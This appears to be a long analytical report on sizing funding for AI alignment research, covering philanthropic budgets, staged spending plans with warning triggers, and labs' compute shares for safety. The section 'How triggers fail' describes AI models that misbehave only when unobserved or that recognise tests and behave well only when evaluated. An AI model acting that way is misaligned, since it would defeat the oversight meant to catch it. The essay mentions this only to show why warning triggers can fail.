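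The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that mixes public, corporate and philanthropic money. The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams applied and 60 received grants. The institute promised another round for summer 2026, but according to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

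The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation, Resolution, more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when the Alignment Project began.

### From society's total to one funder's share

Jones considers $100 billion of US spending easy to justify. A foundation that agreed with him would know that society spends far too little, but it still wouldn't know how large its own budget should be.

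The right budget depends partly on what other funders will do. Suppose a funder makes a $10 million grant, and there was a 60 percent chance that another foundation would have made it instead. On average, the grant adds only $4 million to that project and frees $6 million for the other foundation's next choice. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes a model for dividing donations among causes, notes that this problem is larger in fields with more money, where several funders may want to make the same grant.

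The return on the next grant also differs from the average return. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that in causes such as AI risk, a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year would accomplish only about twice as much with ten times the money. If returns fell smoothly at that rate, the next dollar after a tenfold increase would do a fifth as much good as the next dollar before it. The running example is more optimistic because it gives the large budget four times the effect of the small one. With Karnofsky's ratio, the risk above which the large budget beats the small one would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percent in the optimistic case.

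That guess is now ten years old, and the field can absorb more than it could then. The Alignment Project's applications roughly show what a little more money would have bought. The institute invited 101 teams to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them, at an average of about £450,000. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million. The reviewers evidently thought those projects were weaker, but nobody has published by how much.

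Funding can also grow faster than the supply of people to use it. Coefficient Giving finds more promising projects than people to work on them, and says that its own staff time is the main limit on its growth. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10 percent of that a year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually across all causes. A funder who expects this money to arrive has a reason to spend now on training and new organisations, and less reason to save for projects that later donors will support.

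Finally, a funder has to consider what else the money could do. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to pay for health programmes in poor countries (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Karnofsky's essay cites a GiveWell estimate that about $100 spent on malaria nets prevented the loss of one year of life.

We can put the running example on the same scale. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, costing each of them 40 years of life. If the risk is 3 percent and the small budget removes a twentieth of it, spending $310 billion over ten years saves an expected 490 million years of life, at about $630 per year of life. A government that values a life at $7.5 million should consider that excellent value. A donor who can still buy nets at the 2016 price would do more good by buying them, unless the first few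 billion dollars of research do more than six times as much good per dollar as the small budget as a whole. That is possible if returns fall as steeply as Karnofsky guessed. Counting future generations would also change the comparison, though their enormous numbers bring difficulties.

### How funders justify the size

Coefficient Giving does not publish a probability of catastrophe from which it calculated its $1 billion. It gives two main reasons for growing so quickly. One is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. The other is the expected wave of donations. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more to them than money in two years.

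Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that AI safety first attracted the organisation as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This expected-value reasoning without numbers supports giving the subject attention, but a funder can't use it to choose between spending $100 million and $1 billion. In practice, the amount seems to depend on how many good grants the staff can find. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by the autumn it was on track to nearly triple.

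Berger's letter also describes a more formal principle, that a funder should move money between areas until the last dollar spent in each does the same amount of good. Berger now wants to give this principle less weight, because many of the organisation's best grants went to groups that its staff first had to help create. A search for the best use of the next dollar would have missed these groups because they didn't exist yet. Within AI, Coefficient Giving diversifies its grants and looks for work that seems useful in many futures, which resembles robust satisficing without the simulations.

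The UK government gave a different, partly economic argument for the Alignment Project. Irving called alignment urgent and under-resourced, but the announcement also described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to using AI, and alignment as a way to keep Britain competitive. Even someone who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero could accept the economic argument, and it could justify modest public spending. But companies that sell AI also profit from being trusted, so they might pay for the research themselves.

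### Splitting a budget among worldviews

Coefficient Giving funds both malaria nets and alignment research, and it divides its money among such causes by "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial sums behind each worldview it finds plausible. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours one kind of giving. The foundation's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which emphasise global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. AI safety received about a third of the foundation's total giving in 2025 and will receive about half in 2026.

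Karnofsky's first argument for the practice relies on diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews does five times as much good as each of the others with the same funding, and giving a worldview ten times the money only doubles the good it does. Giving each worldview one unit of money achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten units to the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10. With the same diminishing returns, spreading the money does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

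That limit matters because the gaps can be much larger. Karnofsky calculated that campaigns for caged hens did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good at all if chickens don't matter. Estimates for alignment research vary just as widely with the weight given to future generations. When one worldview implies 10,000 times more good per dollar than the others, even a small chance that it is right favours putting all the money into it. A philanthropist can't go bankrupt as an investor can, so the usual reason for hedging doesn't apply.

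His second argument does not require comparing the worldviews on one scale. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does will give something to everyone's favourite causes. The rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standard, but the others would gain far more. Coefficient Giving now finds this kind of moral argument the most compelling, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

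Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can leave every worldview worse off. Suppose a foundation gives the same amount to malaria and to alignment each year. In the first year, moving $10 million from alignment to malaria would save 3,000 more lives but give up one promising alignment project. In the second year, good alignment projects are plentiful, and moving $10 million back would save 2,000 fewer lives but fund two more projects of the same quality. Compared with keeping the budgets fixed, making both moves would save 1,000 more lives and fund one more project for the same total spending.

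The foundation could fix this by letting the worldviews trade, or by adopting a consistent exchange rate between lives saved and risk reduced. Sempere prefers the second, and thinks a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could develop much better estimates for under $10 million. But he admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. A trade that looked good for both worldviews might therefore turn out to be bad for one. The objection is also weaker against a budget that changes with the available opportunities, and Coefficient Giving's AI budget has changed in this way.

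### Parliaments and risk-averse donors

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a "moral parliament" tool that represents competing worldviews. The user gives each worldview delegates in proportion to how plausible they find it. The worldviews differ on which beings count, how much future people matter and how much risk to accept. The delegates then decide how to spend a budget on projects such as treating tuberculosis, improving the lives of shrimp or preventing an AI catastrophe.

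The voting method affects the result as much as the delegates do. Rethink Priorities filled one parliament to match a survey of effective altruists, about two-thirds of them utilitarians. When the most popular worldview alone determined the allocation, the money went to reducing global catastrophic risks. When the parliament maximised the average value across worldviews, weighted by plausibility, it chose AI and shrimp, because each has enormous stakes under some views. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp. Approval voting spread the budget widely, as did a method that gives each worldview its own share of the money to control and bargain over. The projects are hypothetical, so the result is weak evidence about real charities, but it shows that a funder who uses a parliament still has to choose a decision rule.

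In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a real fund based on a more detailed model. The model compares eight charitable funds, one of them for AI safety, and allocates an assumed $200 million among them in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the cost-effectiveness of the fund that received the money before allocating the next $2 million. Because the researchers don't know which of six voting methods is best, they take a weighted average of the results.

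The model can represent several of the objections to expected value described earlier. A worldview can leave out effects in the distant future as unknowable, give extra weight to the chance of doing harm, or discount very optimistic results. One setting gives progressively less weight to the best 2.5 percent of simulated outcomes. Its effect on AI safety depends on what each simulation records. At a 3 percent risk, the running example's large budget prevents a catastrophe in 0.6 percent of cases. If each simulation recorded whether a catastrophe happened, all of those successes would fall within the best 2.5 percent and lose much of their weight. The running example records the expected loss instead, so the budget could keep most of its value.

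Rethink Priorities acknowledges another limitation that matters for alignment. The model lowers a fund's effectiveness as the fund grows, but cannot distinguish projects that are more likely to achieve nothing from those that are more likely to backfire. A risk-averse donor should care a great deal about the difference. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, which runs the AI fund in the model, and from Coefficient Giving.

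### Committing in stages

A parliament divides a budget at one moment, but a funder can also divide it over time. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It is largest when one choice is irreversible and good information will arrive later. The value of information is how much better the funder expects to do by learning something before choosing.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this problem for AI itself in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, the sectors of an economy can adopt a technology that raises productivity but may prove very harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, and a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it. The best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical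 progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt it too fast because they don't bear all of the damage.

In the model, waiting to adopt the technology keeps society safer while it learns. This doesn't mean funders should also begin slowly, because delaying safety research leaves society exposed. Spending too soon and waiting too long are both hard to undo, since a funder can't recover money it has spent or research time it has lost.

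In a related 2026 result, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo showed that a regulator who judges each policy by its worst case gets the best guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps the pace of development and changes as the regulator learns. Most funders can't limit how fast a lab works, but they can copy the design by setting a rate of spending now and deciding what evidence would change it.

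Small early grants can also create option value. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. The programme reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If the foundation had waited until the risk was clearer, there would have been fewer researchers to hire when it wanted to expand. We chose this example in hindsight because it succeeded, so it doesn't show that most small grants work out this well.

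Individual donors face a similar choice. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* warns that people who save to give later may lose their money in a crash or lose their motivation. It suggests that donors worried about AI safety should give more now.

Planners who use "adaptive pathways" choose a first step, write down the steps that could follow, and agree in advance on the observations that would move them from one step to the next. Mengesha and colleagues point to Dutch flood defence as an example of this "monitor-and-adapt" approach. In a research budget, the observation that triggers a change could be an incident, a test result or a shift in the pace of AI progress. A trigger can raise the budget, or lower it if, for instance, funded research turns out to make models more capable.

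### A two-stage plan in the running example

Suppose the government spends at the small rate for five years. If a warning then appears, it spends at the large rate for the other five. If not, the small budget continues. With a warning, the plan costs

5 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.055 years of GDP

Over the full ten years, the large rate would remove 20 percent of the risk and the small rate would remove 5 percent. If the effect builds up evenly, the plan removes 2.5 percent in the first half and 10 percent in the second, or 12.5 percent in total.

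Assume also that the ten-year risk is either the sceptic's 0.01 percent or one higher value, and that the warning appears at year five if and only if the higher value is true. The table gives each plan's largest regret, in years of GDP.

| Higher value of the risk | Nothing extra | Small budget | Staged plan | Large budget at once | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.098 | Small |
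| 1% | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.098 | Staged |
| 3% | 0.620 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.098 | Large |
| 12% | 2.780 | 2.070 | 1.035 | 0.098 | Large |

The large budget's regret is the money it wastes if the sceptic is right, so it stays the same in every row. The staged plan's regret comes from five years of weaker research and grows with the danger. When the large budget is the better choice for the higher risk, the staged plan's regret is

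0.075 × risk × 120 − 0.045

This reaches 0.098 at a risk of about 1.6 percent. Minimax regret favours staging if the higher value is below that level, and adopting the large budget at once if it is above. Below about 0.55 percent, however, staging has no advantage over keeping the small budget, because even a clear warning would hardly justify the large rate.

A government that accepts probabilities can compare the plans by expected value. If the higher value is 3 percent, staging is best when the chance of that value is between about 2 and 28 percent. Above 28 percent, the government should start with the large budget.

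Suppose the chance is 20 percent. The expected loss is 0.684 years of GDP with the large budget and 0.658 with the staged plan, so the prospect of a perfect warning at year five is worth about 0.026 years of GDP. Learning the truth today would be worth 0.078 years of GDP, three times as much. It may therefore make sense to spend part of the first-stage budget on better tests and monitoring, especially if they can bring the warning forward.

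### How triggers fail

A real warning may never come. The Alignment Project points out that an AI system trying to escape human control might misbehave only in the rare cases where its supervisors are sure to miss it. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, but the model would do it about 1,000 times in 100 million tasks for customers.

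Models may also recognise tests. Developers have reported that some models, while working on a task, produce text saying that they are probably being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when a task looks like a test could pass every check the trigger depends on. The staged plan would be weakest if the most capable models were both the most dangerous and the best at recognising tests, because the warning would then fail in the futures where the government needs it.

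Suppose that, in the running example, the warning fails to appear half the time when the risk is high. Minimax regret then favours spending the large budget at once if the risk is above about 1.2 percent, down from 1.6 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is 3 percent, staging still has a higher expected value than the large budget as long as the warning fails less than about 57 percent of the time. Staging can therefore remain the better choice even with a fairly unreliable trigger, if the danger is moderate and improbable.

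People may disagree about whether an event counts as a trigger. The break-ins during security tests in 2026 would probably have divided a government, since a sceptic could reasonably treat them as configuration errors and a worried researcher could treat them as the expected warning. Mengesha and colleagues note that labs' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know exactly where the threshold for disaster lay, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

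False alarms also waste money. In the running example, five years of spending at the large rate after a false alarm would waste about 0.044 years of GDP. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Monitoring also needs steady funding, or checks become too infrequent to give warning. Mengesha suggests, among other remedies, that organisations post a bond that they forfeit if their trigger occurs and they fail to act.

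Even an undisputed warning may come too late for the money to be useful. A tenfold increase would require researchers, computers and organisations that might not exist yet. If the government took two years to reach the large rate, the staged plan would remove only 9.5 percent of the risk, and the threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent. The second stage may also never happen. The institute doesn't expect to run the Alignment Project's promised summer round in 2026, even though that round did not depend on any warning.

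A funder can reduce its dependence on warnings by reversing the default, so that the budget rises at year five unless there is good evidence that it shouldn't. Even if the evidence never settles the matter and the increase always happens, the largest regret is the same as under the staged plan with a perfect warning, provided the higher value of the risk is between about 1.1 and 1.6 percent. The automatic increase wastes more money if the sceptic is right, but in that range the waste is smaller than the regret from five years of weaker research if the sceptic is wrong.

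This plan is harder to justify on expected value. Its cost and its effect are exactly halfway between those of the small and large budgets, so whatever the probabilities, one of those two does at least as well. The automatic increase therefore suits a funder who wants to limit regret and doesn't trust the warning. A funder who is willing to put a probability on the higher risk should choose the small or the large budget from the start, unless it expects to learn something useful by year five.

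## Setting a lab's share of compute for safety

A foundation can pay researchers, but a lab decides how many of its own chips they may use. People therefore usually describe a lab's safety budget as a safety share, the fraction of its compute, spending or staff that goes to safety work. Proposed shares range from 5 percent to a third. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026.

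### Proposed shares

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. The pledge covered only that compute, so it would shrink as a share of the total whenever OpenAI bought more chips. If a lab's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of today's stock is 2.5 percent of the stock in three years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share.

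In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that safety research was lagging and called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This target covers more than alignment, and because it is a share of spending, a lab could meet it largely by hiring people and use little extra compute.

The most detailed of the three proposals is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It suggests that the US government set compute floors, which are minimum shares of compute that every leading lab would have to devote to particular uses. In its example, at least 70 percent of a lab's compute serves outside customers and at least 25 percent goes to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The 25 percent figure is illustrative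 and not based on a calculation.

AI Futures Project's reasoning is mostly about enforcement. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two. The proposal therefore requires labs to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with some approved exceptions. A lab that used this compute for capability research would be using its own resources and sharing the benefits with its competitors. However, labs may keep their best code out of the experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less relevant. AI Futures Project would set the minimum share at about 5 percent at first, low enough to do little harm if labs used all of it for capability research, and raise it once this compute was producing mainly safety research.

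### What labs report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and gives Anthropic's own figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the estimate of 6 percent for safety work covers 13 to 20 July 2026. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic had no better records to use because it manages compute as one pool and, according to its filing for a stock market listing, assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

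The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, while the 25 percent floor is a share of all compute. If research takes between 60 and 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, as its published accounts roughly suggest, safety takes about 4 percent of the total. The proposed floor is then about six times current practice rather than four.

A lab may devote a larger share of its effort to safety than its share of compute suggests. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Counting publications avoids this problem but has others. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which uses a language model to sort labs' research outputs by title, cautions that one company's index of papers is not comparable with another's front-page blog posts.

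The result also depends on what counts as safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the compute used to run monitoring, not the compute used for research. At 20% overhead, a task that needed 100 chips needs 120, so monitoring takes a sixth of the total. Monitoring may make today's systems safer, but it doesn't produce methods for aligning later ones. A lab that counted it as safety work could report a much larger safety share without doing more research.

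In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much compute to use for safety research.

### A model of one lab

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates what a larger share might achieve. It covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lab's shares of compute for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i) add up to one:

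x + s + i = 1

At "full speed", with no regulation, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ(F) accounts for better models speeding up research. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by only about 29 percent. The takeoff period then lasts only 4.1 months longer, since the lab's compute keeps growing.

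Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

Half of the learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, and might come from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Knowledge lowers the danger from every later model:

monthly danger = (h + k × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger from each month that a model of a given capability is in the world, and k is the danger from each step to a more capable one. Both depend on F. Slower development adds months of exposure to h but leaves the total from k unchanged, apart from the effect of extra knowledge. The danger halves in 8.0 months when 5 percent of compute goes to safety research, and in 5.9 months when 14.8 percent does. If H is the monthly danger added up over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

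A regulator tries to minimize this probability within two limits. Under the service budget, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. Under the deadline, each level of capability can arrive at most 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab if the delay were longer.

### What a larger share buys

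Suppose all the extra compute for safety comes from customers. The value of their services rises with the square root of their compute, so they lose 11.5 percent of that value when their share falls from 45 percent to 0.885² × 45, or 35.2 percent. The safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

The lab does better by putting more compute into safety early. In the best plan Gan found, it starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and gradually cuts that share back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose the same amount overall, but the risk falls to 51 percent.

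| Risk at full speed | Safety share of 14.8% throughout | Most of the safety research early |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The last row applies the same method to the 3 percent risk in the running example. In every row, the constant share cuts H by 38 percent and the early plan by 49 percent.

Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, because more of it is still to come. Devoting compute to safety early also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful. The advice to devote a larger share early could reverse only if a given share came to produce more than about three times as much safety knowledge by the end of the period as at the start. That is possible if AI systems take over the research. AI Futures Project considers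 time late in the takeoff period more valuable partly for this reason.

The two timetables also seem to conflict, because the proposed floor starts at 5 percent and rises, while Gan's plan starts high and falls. A government could reconcile them by testing the floor before the takeoff period, so that the publication rules already work when the larger share is needed. AI Futures Project recommends starting such a trial now, with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

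These results depend on how productive safety research is. AI Futures Project had suggested, "for the sake of example", that full speed carries a 75 percent risk and that careful regulation might reduce it to about 40 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect. Under that assumption, early spending leaves a risk of 51 percent. The figure rises to 58 percent if the pause would reduce the risk only to 50 percent, and falls to 43 percent if the pause would reduce it to 30 percent.

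The model is far more optimistic about safety research than the running example, in which even the large budget removes at most 20 percent of the risk. We can put its cost on the same scale. Suppose the services of AI companies are worth 10 percent of GDP. Losing 2.1 months of them costs about 0.0175 years of GDP, so early spending that removes 49 percent of the risk is worthwhile above

0.0175 / (0.49 × 120) = 0.03 percent

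If it removed only 5 percent of the risk, the threshold would be 0.29 percent. Both thresholds are below the example's 0.38 percent risk and above the sceptic's 0.01 percent. Moving compute may therefore be a cheap way to fund safety research, provided the research doesn't backfire.

### Who should give up the compute

The extra compute could also come from capability research. Each percentage point taken from it delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to each model for longer. On balance, a point taken from research reduces the danger 25 percent more than a point taken from serving customers.

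That delay also hurts customers, because they get better models later and wait longer for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends. If those chips can serve customers immediately, the customers' share jumps to 95 percent at that point, and postponing the jump does a lot of harm. It is then better to take the safety compute from customers. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45 percent, delay does little harm, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research as well. The threshold is a customers' share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period, above which the safety compute should come from customers alone and below which it should come from both.

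People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on Gan's threshold, which is the same whether the full-speed risk is 5 or 90 percent. Changing the starting probability scales the danger at every moment by the same factor. The danger prevented by moving compute from either source scales by that factor too, so the comparison between the two sources stays the same.

| Change to the model | Research should also pay if customers' later share is below | Who should give up compute |
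|---|---|---|
| None, or any full-speed risk from 5% to 90% | 63.5% | Depends on whether the chips can serve customers |
| Capability research uses 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research, in either case |
| Capability research uses 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers, in either case |
| Value of services flattens faster (fourth root) | 239.9% | Research, in either case |
| Value of services flattens more slowly (power of ¾) | 42.9% | Customers, in either case |
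| Service budget of 34.5% | 106.5% | Research, in either case |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers, in either case |

A threshold above 100 percent means that research should pay however many chips can serve customers later.

Compute for safety should come from capability research if research uses more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Figures that Gan collects put research at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. A figure from the research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research share at about 60 percent in 2025. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not serve paying customers. Gan concludes that, on these figures, a lab should slow its capability research to make room for safety. That is plausible but not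 certain, since the 73 percent includes compute for free users and for the company's internal use.

The value of customer services is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much an extra unit of AI use is worth to people who already have a lot. Short-run estimates of how demand responds to price suggest that the value of each extra unit falls very quickly as use grows, which again favours taking compute from research. Demand may respond differently once customers have had years to adapt.

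### Fixing the share before the facts are known

A regulator would have to set the shares without knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible "technologies". In some, the research is more or less productive than expected, loses part of its value for stronger models, or also advances capability. In others, the danger continues after the takeoff period. The regulator uses minimax regret, choosing the constant shares whose largest regret across the 13 technologies is smallest. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best constant shares for the true technology.

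If the freed chips can serve customers, the rule allocates 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. The table shows six of the 13 technologies.

| What turns out to be true | Risk at full speed | Risk with the chosen shares | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
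| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| It advances capability and benefits from growing compute | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |
| Danger continues after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |

In the ten technologies without capability spillover, regret is at most 0.15 points at this service budget and 0.28 points at the larger budgets Gan tested, so in these cases the regulator can choose nearly the best available shares without knowing how productive the research is. If the regulator could learn one thing in advance, it should be whether there is spillover. A reliable answer would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether the research was weak would not reduce it.

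When safety research also improves the models, customers lose less, so a regulator who had known about this spillover could have moved more compute to safety within the same service budget. The regret comes more from this missed opportunity than from added danger, since with the same shares, spillover raises the risk only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. In the running example, by contrast, research backfires because of spillover. Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. If the true figure were much higher, there would be more reason to worry about spillover.

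Low regret can also coexist with high risk. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen shares leave a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe, yet regret is zero because no other constant shares that customers could afford would do better. A government facing that risk would need to consider a larger service budget or a different policy, such as stopping development.

### Promising a maximum level of risk

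Fixed shares are relatively easy to check, but as the table shows, they let the risk vary enormously. A risk ceiling instead caps the monthly risk and lets the speed of development adjust. AI Futures Project considers this the better approach in principle, and gives an example in which independent assessors hold each company to a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every lab.

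A regulator cannot promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline without knowing something about how productive safety research is. The minimum mentioned earlier, 0.57 times the assumed productivity, comes from Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee that both promises can be kept, since the lab also needs compute to develop the models. At half or a quarter of the assumed productivity, two of the 13 possibilities above, no allocation of compute could keep both promises.

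Gan shows that a plan called "learn-then-replay" comes fairly close to this minimum. The lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then starts the full-speed development path after a delay. Its compute quadruples in a year, so after a 12-month delay it can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. With this plan, the lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least about 0.69 of the assumed value, which is 21 percent above the theoretical minimum.

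At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers would receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, compared with about 0.4 percent under the 14.8 percent safety share. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the lab can keep both promises by learning for only 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 percent. Better evidence about productivity would help both the lab's customers and the regulator because it would allow a shorter pause.

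### Why a lab may choose too little

Both of Gan's papers assume a single lab that carries out the regulator's plan and has no aims of its own. A deadline stands in for a rival, so the model leaves out how a rival would react. The papers also assume how dangerous each level of capability is. They measure the value of services with an index instead of in money, so the model does not show how much revenue a lab would lose.

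Other economists model the race between firms. Gan describes a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. In an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that each team has an incentive to skimp on safety to finish first, and that more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely.

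A simple example shows how this works. Suppose two equally good labs face a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, and each can remove a fifth of that original risk by moving compute to safety. A lab that does this alone reduces its chance of winning the race from 50 to 45 percent. A lab that cares only about winning and surviving to enjoy it sees these results:

| Who moves compute to safety | Risk of catastrophe | Lab A's chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe | Lab A's chance of winning and surviving |
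|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 3.0% | 50% | 48.5% |
| Only A | 2.4% | 45% | 43.9% |
| Only B | 2.4% | 55% | 53.7% |
| Both labs | 1.8% | 50% | 49.1% |

Both labs do better if both move compute to safety than if neither does, but each does even better if only the other moves it. Lab A would move compute on its own initiative only if the risk exceeded about 36 percent, far above the thresholds that justify safety spending for a government in the running example. A low safety share is therefore only weak evidence that a lab's managers consider the risk small.

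One argument for a compute floor that applies to every lab is that none would lose its place in the race by obeying. Voluntary pledges such as OpenAI's leave the incentive to underspend unchanged. But a domestic floor cannot bind foreign rivals. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US labs stopped, which is the source of Gan's 12-month deadline. The project still recommends starting with domestic rules, partly because China might follow and partly because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so slower US progress would slow them too.
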